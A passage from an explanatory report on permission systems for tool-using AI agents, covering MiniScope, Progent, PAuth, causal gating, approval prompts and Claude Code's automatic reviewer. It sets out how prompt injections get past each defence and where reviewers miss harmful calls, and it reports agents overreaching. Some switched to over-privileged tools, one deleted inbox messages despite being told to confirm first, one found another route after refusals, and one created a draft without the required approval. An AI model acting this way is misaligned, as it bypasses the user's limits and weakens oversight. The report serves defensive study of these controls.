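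There is no federal standard for agent identity yet. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, would run it. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

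By November 2026 the centre had released a summary of those comments and an online resource hub, but not a draft project description. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE was still inviting comments on whether a demonstration was the right approach. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI". NIST has moved faster on the credentials themselves. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which a developer can apply to an agent's tokens without waiting for the project.

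### Fixed roles and their limits

Large companies usually define roles, such as "support assistant", and give each role a set of permissions instead of granting permissions one by one. Roles suit employees, whose duties change slowly. Microsoft describes how they go wrong for agents. A team gives an agent a role with broad read access because its first job is only to find problems. When the agent is later expected to fix those problems, the team grants it wider access than it needs instead of redesigning the role, and nobody reviews that access afterward.

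Microsoft advises building roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and separating reading from writing. The agent keeps a minimal role and receives further permissions for a limited time when a workflow needs them. Microsoft also recommends analysing an agent's roles together.

AWS adds a ceiling, which it calls a permission boundary, that holds even if somebody later edits the role. It also recommends a session policy, which narrows the credentials issued for one task. An agent may then do only what all three allow:

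permissions in force = role ∩ ceiling ∩ session policy

Suppose the support agent's role lets it read orders, change addresses and issue refunds, and a hurried developer adds permission to delete orders. If the ceiling omits deletion, the agent still can't delete orders. If the session policy for a job allows only reading, the agent can't issue refunds during that job, even though its role permits them.

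AWS suggests generating a role's permissions from logs of what the agent has used. This works well for an ordinary program, but an agent may have called more powerful tools than the job required, and a role built from its logs would permanently grant those unneeded permissions. The role would also lack permissions needed only for legitimate tasks that haven't come up yet.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, ICML 2026) raises a more basic objection. Companies typically give an agent its credentials at configuration time, so during every task it has access to every tool its role might need. If the support agent handles 1,000 messages a week and 80 concern refunds, a fixed role lets it issue refunds during the other 920, any of which could contain an injected instruction. Making the role smaller doesn't solve this, because the agent needs the refund permission for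 the 80 refund messages.

Noyan would keep roles, but only as upper limits on permissions. Within those limits, a classifier would estimate which permissions the current task needs, and a set of rules would forbid dangerous combinations. The evidence so far concerns the role limits. Noyan generated 600 workplace tasks, labelled each with the permissions it required out of a list of fifteen, and compared the labels with a company policy. Revising the tasks and the policy together reduced conflicts with the role limits from 46 to 3. This method is useful for finding roles that don't fit the work, but, as Noyan acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the architecture performs well.

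Microsoft and AWS both recommend temporary permissions on top of a limited role, so their advice is closer to Noyan's than the criticism of fixed roles suggests. They differ from Noyan on who works out what a task needs. A session policy is easy to write when a developer has defined the workflow in advance, but for the support agent, a person or program has to choose between the reading policy and the refund policy after a customer's message arrives. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, reported in October that Microsoft was adding controls to its products that grant an agent access for each task and tighten it as the agent's risk rises.

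## Limiting each tool call to the task

Broad permissions would be less dangerous if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools. Three have ordinary permissions, and three have more than the task needs, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a safety check. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that each tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needs the extra permissions.

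The researchers also made the ordinary tools fail with errors such as dropped connections. An agent had five turns, and it failed the test if it used a powerful tool while an ordinary one was still untried. Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. These switches gained nothing, because the errors had nothing to do with permissions. All eleven models predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better.

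Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce its use of over-privileged tools. It cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's use of over-privileged tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another model, over-privileged use rose. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

An easier remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege and cost to its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the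 agent had tried the ordinary ones. With an added instruction to prefer low privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Almost half the scenarios were still not completed that way, so software outside the model has to do much of the limiting.

### MiniScope: the smallest sufficient set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The program holds the user's credentials, and the agent starts with no permissions. For each request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permission scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any not already granted. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks each call against the granted scopes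 and attaches the real credential only if the call passes.

MiniScope compares scopes using each service's public documentation, which lists the methods (operations such as "add an event") that each scope permits. It places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first permits everything the second does and more. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, `events.owned.readonly` permits more methods than `events.readonly`, although its name sounds narrower.

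Finding the smallest set takes some calculation, because several scopes can permit the same method. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Zhu and colleagues therefore state the choice as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The program is then

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ over all scopes *v*

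subject to Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes that cover call *i*, for every call *i* in the plan.

A scope covers a call if it permits the call or sits above a scope that does. A scope's penalty is the number of methods it permits.

Suppose the support agent has to book a parcel collection in the shop's calendar. It needs to read the calendar's time zone, list existing events and add a new one. The costs and the simplified hierarchy here are illustrative.

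| Scope | Cost | Time zone | List events | Add event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `calendars.readonly` | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| B: `events.readonly` | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| C: `events` | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: `readonly` | 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| E: full calendar access | 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three calls give three constraints:

- time zone: A + D + E ≥ 1
- list events: B + C + D + E ≥ 1
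- add event: C + E ≥ 1

The last constraint requires C or E. E alone satisfies every constraint, at a cost of 37. C satisfies the last two constraints at a cost of 11 and leaves only the time zone, which A covers at a cost of 1 and D at 14. The answer is A and C, at a total cost of 12. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would also have included B, which adds nothing to C. If the owner had granted D earlier, MiniScope would fix D at 1, and the only other scope the agent would need is C.

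Even the smallest set of scopes is broader than the task. Scope C lets the agent change or delete every event in the calendar, when it only needs to add one.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. Each application has between 32 and 247 methods, far more than most simulated test applications. A language model wrote the requests, some needing one call and others several calls across three applications. The researchers also had language models choose the scopes. Proprietary models found the smallest set of scopes in 70 to 83% of cases, and open-weight models in 20 to 34%. The models did worse on longer plans and deeper hierarchies.

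By the same calculation, six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their listed tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested scopes that permitted 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although it advertised only reading.

MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the agent's running time. The simplest requests took 2.92 seconds without MiniScope, 3.04 seconds with it, and 6.49 seconds when a model chose the scopes. These times exclude the wait for the user's approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

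MiniScope fits permissions to the agent's plan, which an attacker may have influenced. If an injected instruction adds a deletion to the plan, the user sees a request for a broader scope and can refuse it. But if the instruction only changes the recipient of an email, the plan needs no new scope, so MiniScope allows the email.

### Progent: rules on names and arguments

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, can restrict the recipient because its rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. For a customer asking about order 48213, the rules might look like this in simplified notation:

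```text
allow lookup_order when order_id == "48213"
allow send_reply   when conversation == 881
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so that it can try something else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before any outside material has arrived. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′*. Progent applies the change automatically only if

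A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

where A(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows. A change that would allow even one new call needs approval, from a person or from settings the owner has chosen. An injected instruction might fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't silently add a permission.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers also used to test CaMeL and FIDES. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before, and only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

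Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The low attack rates are therefore good evidence that the rule-writing model rarely proposed what the attacker wanted, but they don't measure how well the approval step works. The initial rules alone reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and because hostile tool results may cause a policy update that loosens the limits. The solver addresses the second problem only if whoever approves expansions is willing to refuse some. At night the shop has nobody to ask, and if it denies every expansion, the agent can't issue a refund when an email shows that one is needed. Accepting every expansion leaves the decision to a model that has read the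 email.

Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into preferring his product to other valid choices.

### PAuth: permissions derived from the request

*Beyond OAuth* proposes a system called PAuth, in which the services work out what a request permits. The user signs the text of her request, and every service involved receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a description, called a slice, of the call that the service should expect.

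Suppose a user asks her agent to check her Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, for a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000. Chase can't trust the agent to report the balance, so Citi puts it in a signed "envelope" that also records its source. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 without asking anyone. If the agent tries to send $301, or to send $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user.

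The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls to ask the user. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run without interruption as originally worded, and all 100 after the researchers made the vague ones specific. For example, one instruction said to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", and the researchers replaced that phrase with the names of the two channels. This rewriting is a substantial part of the work, because somebody first has to find out which channels are necessary.

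When a value depends on a model's reading of free text, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no real value can match, so the service always asks the user. Nearly everything the support agent does depends on reading an email, so an instruction such as "deal with this message" would produce constant questions. PAuth also reveals the full request to every service involved. The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and each service pays this separately.

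### Hiding tools until they are needed

Progent and PAuth check a call after the model has chosen it. A harness can also leave a tool off the model's list until the task requires it, as AgenTRIM does. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, AgenTRIM reconstructs and verifies the tools' interfaces before the agent starts. While the agent works, it adapts the list of available tools at each step and takes the current status into account when validating calls. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo's attacks. In the shop, such a filter could withhold the refund tool while the agent answers a question about delivery. Once the tool is on the list, another check has to catch a refund for the wrong order.

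A harness can also give an agent only the skills that suit its role. The support agent would receive the skill for converting spreadsheets but not one for editing the website. This doesn't help when a skill the role needs does too much, which is the problem SkillScope was built to detect.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add an explicit measure of risk. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, needs a description of every tool that states what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must be true before an agent may use it. For sending email, the required fact might be that someone has confirmed the recipient. The method searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score, where

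score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action has a risk of 4. Each step scores 1 plus λ times its risk, and the owner sets λ according to how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. A single irreversible action scores 1 + 4λ, while three harmless steps to the same goal score 3, so the method selects the longer route once λ exceeds 0.5. It then shows the model only the next tool in the sequence, provided the required facts are in place. If no trusted step can establish a missing fact, the method stops and requests help.

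Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 100 simulated tools. When an agent could see all of them, every injected instruction succeeded, because the test agent was designed to obey any instruction it could. Showing only the tools needed for the next step, without regard to risk, reduced the success rate to 25%, and causal gating reduced it to zero. Seven commercial and open-weight models produced the same rates, 25% without the risk gate and zero with it. These uniform results mostly reflect which tools were available, since no model can call a tool that the harness withholds.

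With λ at 2, the agent completed every task. With λ at 0.5, it failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The protection also broke down when injected text could establish one of the required facts, which a real deployment might have trouble preventing. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to establish that the agent may delete it. Iyer and Babu require such facts to come from verified metadata or a user's explicit action, so the shop would have to build a reliable source for each one. Even then, causal gating does not check the arguments the agent passes to a visible tool.

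### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes charging an agent for extra permissions by the minute. The agent always holds a small baseline and can borrow more within limits that its owner sets. A "ceiling" rules out some combinations entirely, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Each loan expires, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. Without a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

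cost per minute = *s* × total weight of the borrowed permissions

with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three Rule of Two properties, *s* is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the agent can't acquire the third at any price.

In the proposal's worked example, a coding agent has to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute, while reading and writing uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that reads first, borrows write access for only six minutes and then returns both permissions uses 93.

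The example also includes an attack, in which an injected instruction makes the agent borrow read access to its owner's private projects one after another. The agent gets access to eight of the 48 before its remaining budget is too small for the next. The ceiling prevents it from publishing any of them. That restriction matters more than the budget, because the attacker holds access to each project for at least 11 minutes and an agent can read one in seconds.

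These figures come from an illustrative simulation whose parameters the researchers chose. Parkinson and colleagues' experiment tested one assumption behind the proposal, that agents choose differently when they can see what a permission costs, but it did not include an enforced budget. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. The support agent needs all three Rule of Two properties, so the ceiling would block its ordinary work unless the owner approved exceptions.

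### Authorizing effects instead of tool names

In November 2026, Wei and Xiong proposed replacing permissions to use tools with permissions to cause effects. Each effect specifies an action, what it acts on, who receives the result and, where relevant, an amount. Before the agent plans anything, a grant lists the effects the task may have. For the support agent, the grant might allow reading order 48213, disclosing the order's status to Ana and refunding up to €40.

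Each tool call has an "effect contract", a signed list of everything the call could cause. Software permits the call only if

effects in the contract ⊆ effects in the grant

and if further conditions hold, such as a required approval or a sufficient remaining budget. This restores the restriction that a mail credential loses. If the grant allows the agent to disclose a summary to Alice, and an injected line tells it to copy the summary to Bob, the contract for that email contains an effect that the grant lacks. The software refuses the call without having to recognise an attack. If the user wrote a looser grant that allowed either recipient, the injected line could still steer the agent to Bob.

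The model also compares plans. Of the two ways to prepare a report described earlier, the software would offer the one that discloses nothing and treat the other as a request for more authority. A shared ledger would reserve each purchase before it happens, to prevent two agents from buying the same item.

Wei and Xiong prove that outside data cannot widen the set of permitted effects, as long as the contracts are complete and every effect passes through a check. Both conditions are hard to meet. A service could forward data to another company without listing this in its contract, and a contract for a command line would have to include almost anything a script can do. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that they have specified the model but not yet measured it in deployment.

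### Who decides what a task needs

All of these systems can enforce a limit, but someone or something has to set it first. A customer might write, "My last few orders went wrong, please put it right." She might want refunds, replacements or a corrected address, and "last few" could mean two orders or five.

| System | What determines the limit | Likely result of the vague request |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The agent's plan and the user's approval | Scopes for whatever the agent plans to do |
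| Progent | A model's reading of the request, and an approver | A guess at the orders, or a rule that covers too many |
| PAuth | A model's reading of the request at each service | A question to the user |
| Causal gating | The developer's description of each tool | A refund tool that appears once its required facts hold, whether or not a refund is due |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner's limits and budget | Any permitted action the agent can afford |
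| Effects-based model | A grant issued before the agent plans | A grant as broad as its issuer's interpretation |

PAuth takes the most cautious approach, but it requires interrupting someone. This difficulty did not arise in the experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* because the researchers supplied each task's permissions.

A manipulated request is worse than a vague one. Progent and PAuth both assume that the user's request is honest, which is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the support agent's requests come from strangers. PAuth would derive a precise permission from "Refund order 48213 in full" even if the parcel had arrived safely. The shop could instead treat its own standing instruction as the request and the email as untrusted data, but then even an honest customer's refund would need an expansion under Progent or a question under PAuth.

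The shop therefore still needs limits that don't depend on the request, such as those set by the refund function in its database. Task-based permissions can further narrow what the agent may do within those limits, so that misreading a request does less harm.

### Comparing the results

Four of these systems have results that bear on the shop's choice. Elastic least privilege and the effects-based model are still proposals.

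| System | Attacks stopped | Legitimate work affected | User effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Not measured | Scopes always cover the submitted plan | Confirmation for 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests |
| Progent | AgentDojo: success rate of 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it. ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with | Usefulness maintained | Approval for 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo |
| PAuth | All 634 altered calls | 29 of 100 tasks interrupted as first worded, none after rewriting | A question for every call outside the request |
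| Causal gating | Success rate down from 25% to zero, compared with filtering that ignores risk | None refused at λ = 2, but half of the tasks needing a risky tool at λ = 0.5 | Depends on how many facts a person must confirm |

The systems can't be ranked by the second column because its figures come from different kinds of tests. Progent's figures count attacks that succeeded against a working agent. PAuth's count individual calls that the researchers altered themselves, and causal gating's come from a benchmark that its developers built around the tools it hides. Overhead is also hard to compare, because MiniScope's is measured in running time, PAuth's in cents, and causal gating's in the amount of text that models processed, which rose by about 17%. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring wrongly refused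 calls, delay and the burden on users alongside attacks prevented. Wei and Xiong would also measure how long an agent can keep acting after someone revokes its permission.

The tests also treat the user's response to approval requests differently. Progent calculates its attack rates as if the user approves everything. PAuth reports a perfect score, but it counts a call as blocked as soon as the user is asked to approve it. If the user approved every request, all 634 altered calls would go through.

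## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

The shop can always allow its support agent to look up an order and always block it from deleting one. A refund of €180 is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so somebody has to decide when the agent requests it. The harness can show the user an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse an action before it runs. It can also reuse an answer the user gave earlier, or send the call to an automatic reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place.

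| How the harness decides | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | Answers every prompt | People stop reading the prompts |
| Remembers an answer | Answers once for a tool, site or folder | The answer may not suit a later call |
| Uses an automatic reviewer | Steps in when the reviewer blocks something | The user doesn't see the harmful calls it allows |

Approval prompts and automatic reviewers both depend on software that holds a tool call until it is approved or rejected. A written instruction to ask first does not hold the call. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting".

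### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to approve them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts in its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were harmless.

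Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People protecting their own files might do better than these testers, who worked in a test environment, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

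Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users probably reject some plans only because they prefer a different approach, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and built a survey from the recurring themes. Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

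Asked what they wanted, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting records of the agent's actions, 56.1% chose finer controls over permissions or resources, and 47.7% chose more transparency about the agent's activity. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. The respondents were volunteers recruited from the researchers' contacts and from sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. The answers about careful reading are also self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people may overstate how carefully they read.

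Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, although an agent with read-only access can still disclose what it reads. A majority (58.9%) would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but the support agent cannot work without such access.

One practitioner interviewed refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, if an employee refuses a refund, the agent might order the customer a free replacement instead.

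### Remembered answers and rules written in advance

An "Always allow" button reduces the number of prompts, but people often press it only for that reason. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used it simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. Anthropic found a similar pattern among far more people. It reported in August that 62% of Claude Code users had either run the tool with prompts switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many had also saved rules that allow any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost any command.

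A harness can make remembered approvals safer by narrowing what each one covers. ConLeash, the system that *Options, Not Clicks* tests, reuses an approval only within limits on the tool and its arguments, and prompts the user again when a call exceeds them. For example, an employee who approved a €20 refund would see a new prompt for a €200 one. The system could not interpret some limits that participants wrote in their own words, such as "don't touch my photos".

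Yan tested whether people do better when they write general rules before the agent starts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the 10 actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

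| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Automatic reviewer, then prompts | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Rules written by the participant | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. No task required private information, so "never" would not have interfered with the work, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never".

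Participants may have wanted some of this overreach. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. That can't explain the gap between the groups, since everyone faced the same seven actions. The rules group's higher approval rate could partly reflect who saw the prompts, because the wariest people had already set some actions to "never" and weren't asked about them. But the group also blocked less overreach overall, even counting these automatic refusals. More than half of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those who joined before. Yan's experiment does not show why the group approved more, and nothing real was at stake. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well the design protected them.

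The automatic reviewer in this experiment flagged every overreach action, but people still allowed nearly half of them. When a reviewer passes difficult cases to a person, the protection it provides in those cases depends on that person's answers.

Software could also predict how a user would answer a prompt. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's decisions about sharing data with an agent's tools, and predicted a person's next choice from the context of the request and their earlier choices. This could spare users many prompts, but Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. Accuracy can also mislead, because if a user approves 97% of prompts, a program that approves everything is 97% accurate but blocks no harmful calls.

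Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a platform for comparing such designs. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts. User input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, which, as Yan notes, may not fit a later case. Brigham and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and often only the user knows. Because the users were simulated, the comparison shows how each design performs at an assumed level of fatigue but cannot establish how tired real people become.

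### Twenty-one proposals and five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It excludes 9 of an initial 30 proposals because they concerned models without tools, set the same policy for every user, or described no concrete system. For each remaining system, it records how users state a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how the system enforces those rules.

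The 21 systems reviewed have three common aims. Twelve try to save the user work, eleven state their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgment. No system fully achieves all three. Progent and MiniScope, for example, combine formal rules with enforcement by ordinary software, but they leave the user to write rules or answer prompts. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

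In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also examined five commercial agents. They set up new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or shared a local folder, and tried the same kinds of task under every available setting. They then revoked access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve anything in advance |
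| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could set no permission policy for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude chatbot | It created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Old sessions kept their access to a folder, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
| Codex | Automatic review was off by default and had its own switch, which applied to every tool in the session |

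A permission setting may apply in one mode of a product but not in another. A ChatGPT user who had to approve every Gmail action in the chat could switch to agent mode, where the agent worked through a browser and could take the same kind of action without an approval prompt.

The Claude finding is well documented. The browser's log marked the call as needing no approval, and the researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times across June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm by itself, but under this setting users were supposed to be prompted. Michael and Roesner believe that an automatic reviewer approved the draft, which is plausible, though they could not inspect Anthropic's software. Claude's explanation, that it had inferred permission from the request, is weak evidence, as is the explanation from Replit's agent. Codex handled the same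 choice more openly, although its users could not turn on automatic review for only some tools.

In Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. Users could prevent this only through the operating system's own controls or by uninstalling the app.

All five products may have changed since. Anthropic announced in October that an automatic reviewer would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and Team plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now says users can approve actions manually, have Claude review them automatically, or skip all approvals, and it explains where to revoke a website they have always allowed. Anthropic still documents three settings for connectors, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", which a company can impose on all its staff. Hartherz, in *Claude*,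 a short guide to read-only connectors, warns that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when automatic review is on. This is one developer's observation, but "Blocked" is the safer choice for a company that wants certainty.

### How Claude Code's reviewer works

A permission mode determines which tool calls run without an approval prompt. These are the main modes that Anthropic documented for Claude Code in November 2026.

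| Mode | What happens without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Research, but normally no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Whatever the automatic reviewer or a standing rule allows |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Rules that block a tool apply in every mode, and an "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode. Auto mode launched as a preview on 24 March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for individual and Team subscribers in August, and current versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan, with some exceptions.

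As Anthropic described it in March, a call in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It ignores saved rules broad enough to allow any command, so those commands still go to the reviewer.
2. Reading files, searching them, and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
3. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
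4. If the quick check flags the call, the model reasons through it more carefully and makes the final decision.
5. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text from a hostile web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer sometimes lacks a fact it needs. A separate check scans tool results for prompt injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds a likely one.

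The reviewer has to check whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The reviewer is supposed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer, and the deletion would be hard to undo.

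### Error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of calls and published the results with and without the more careful second look.

| Test | Calls | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real calls that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Allowed a harmful call | 6.6% | 17% |
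| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed a harmful call | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets through roughly three times as many harmful calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from actions agents actually attempted, but it represents only about nine calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

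Later results look better. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The reviewer missed 12% of the synthetic cases that Apollo Research, a safety company, used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

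Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without a reviewer, so the reviewer accounts for little of their resistance. OpenAI has released a new version of its reviewer since the test.

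All these figures come from the company that sells the product, though outside firms ran some of the tests. They are good evidence that automatic review is better than prompts people no longer read, but they do not show that it is better than a careful person. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

### Twenty harmful calls

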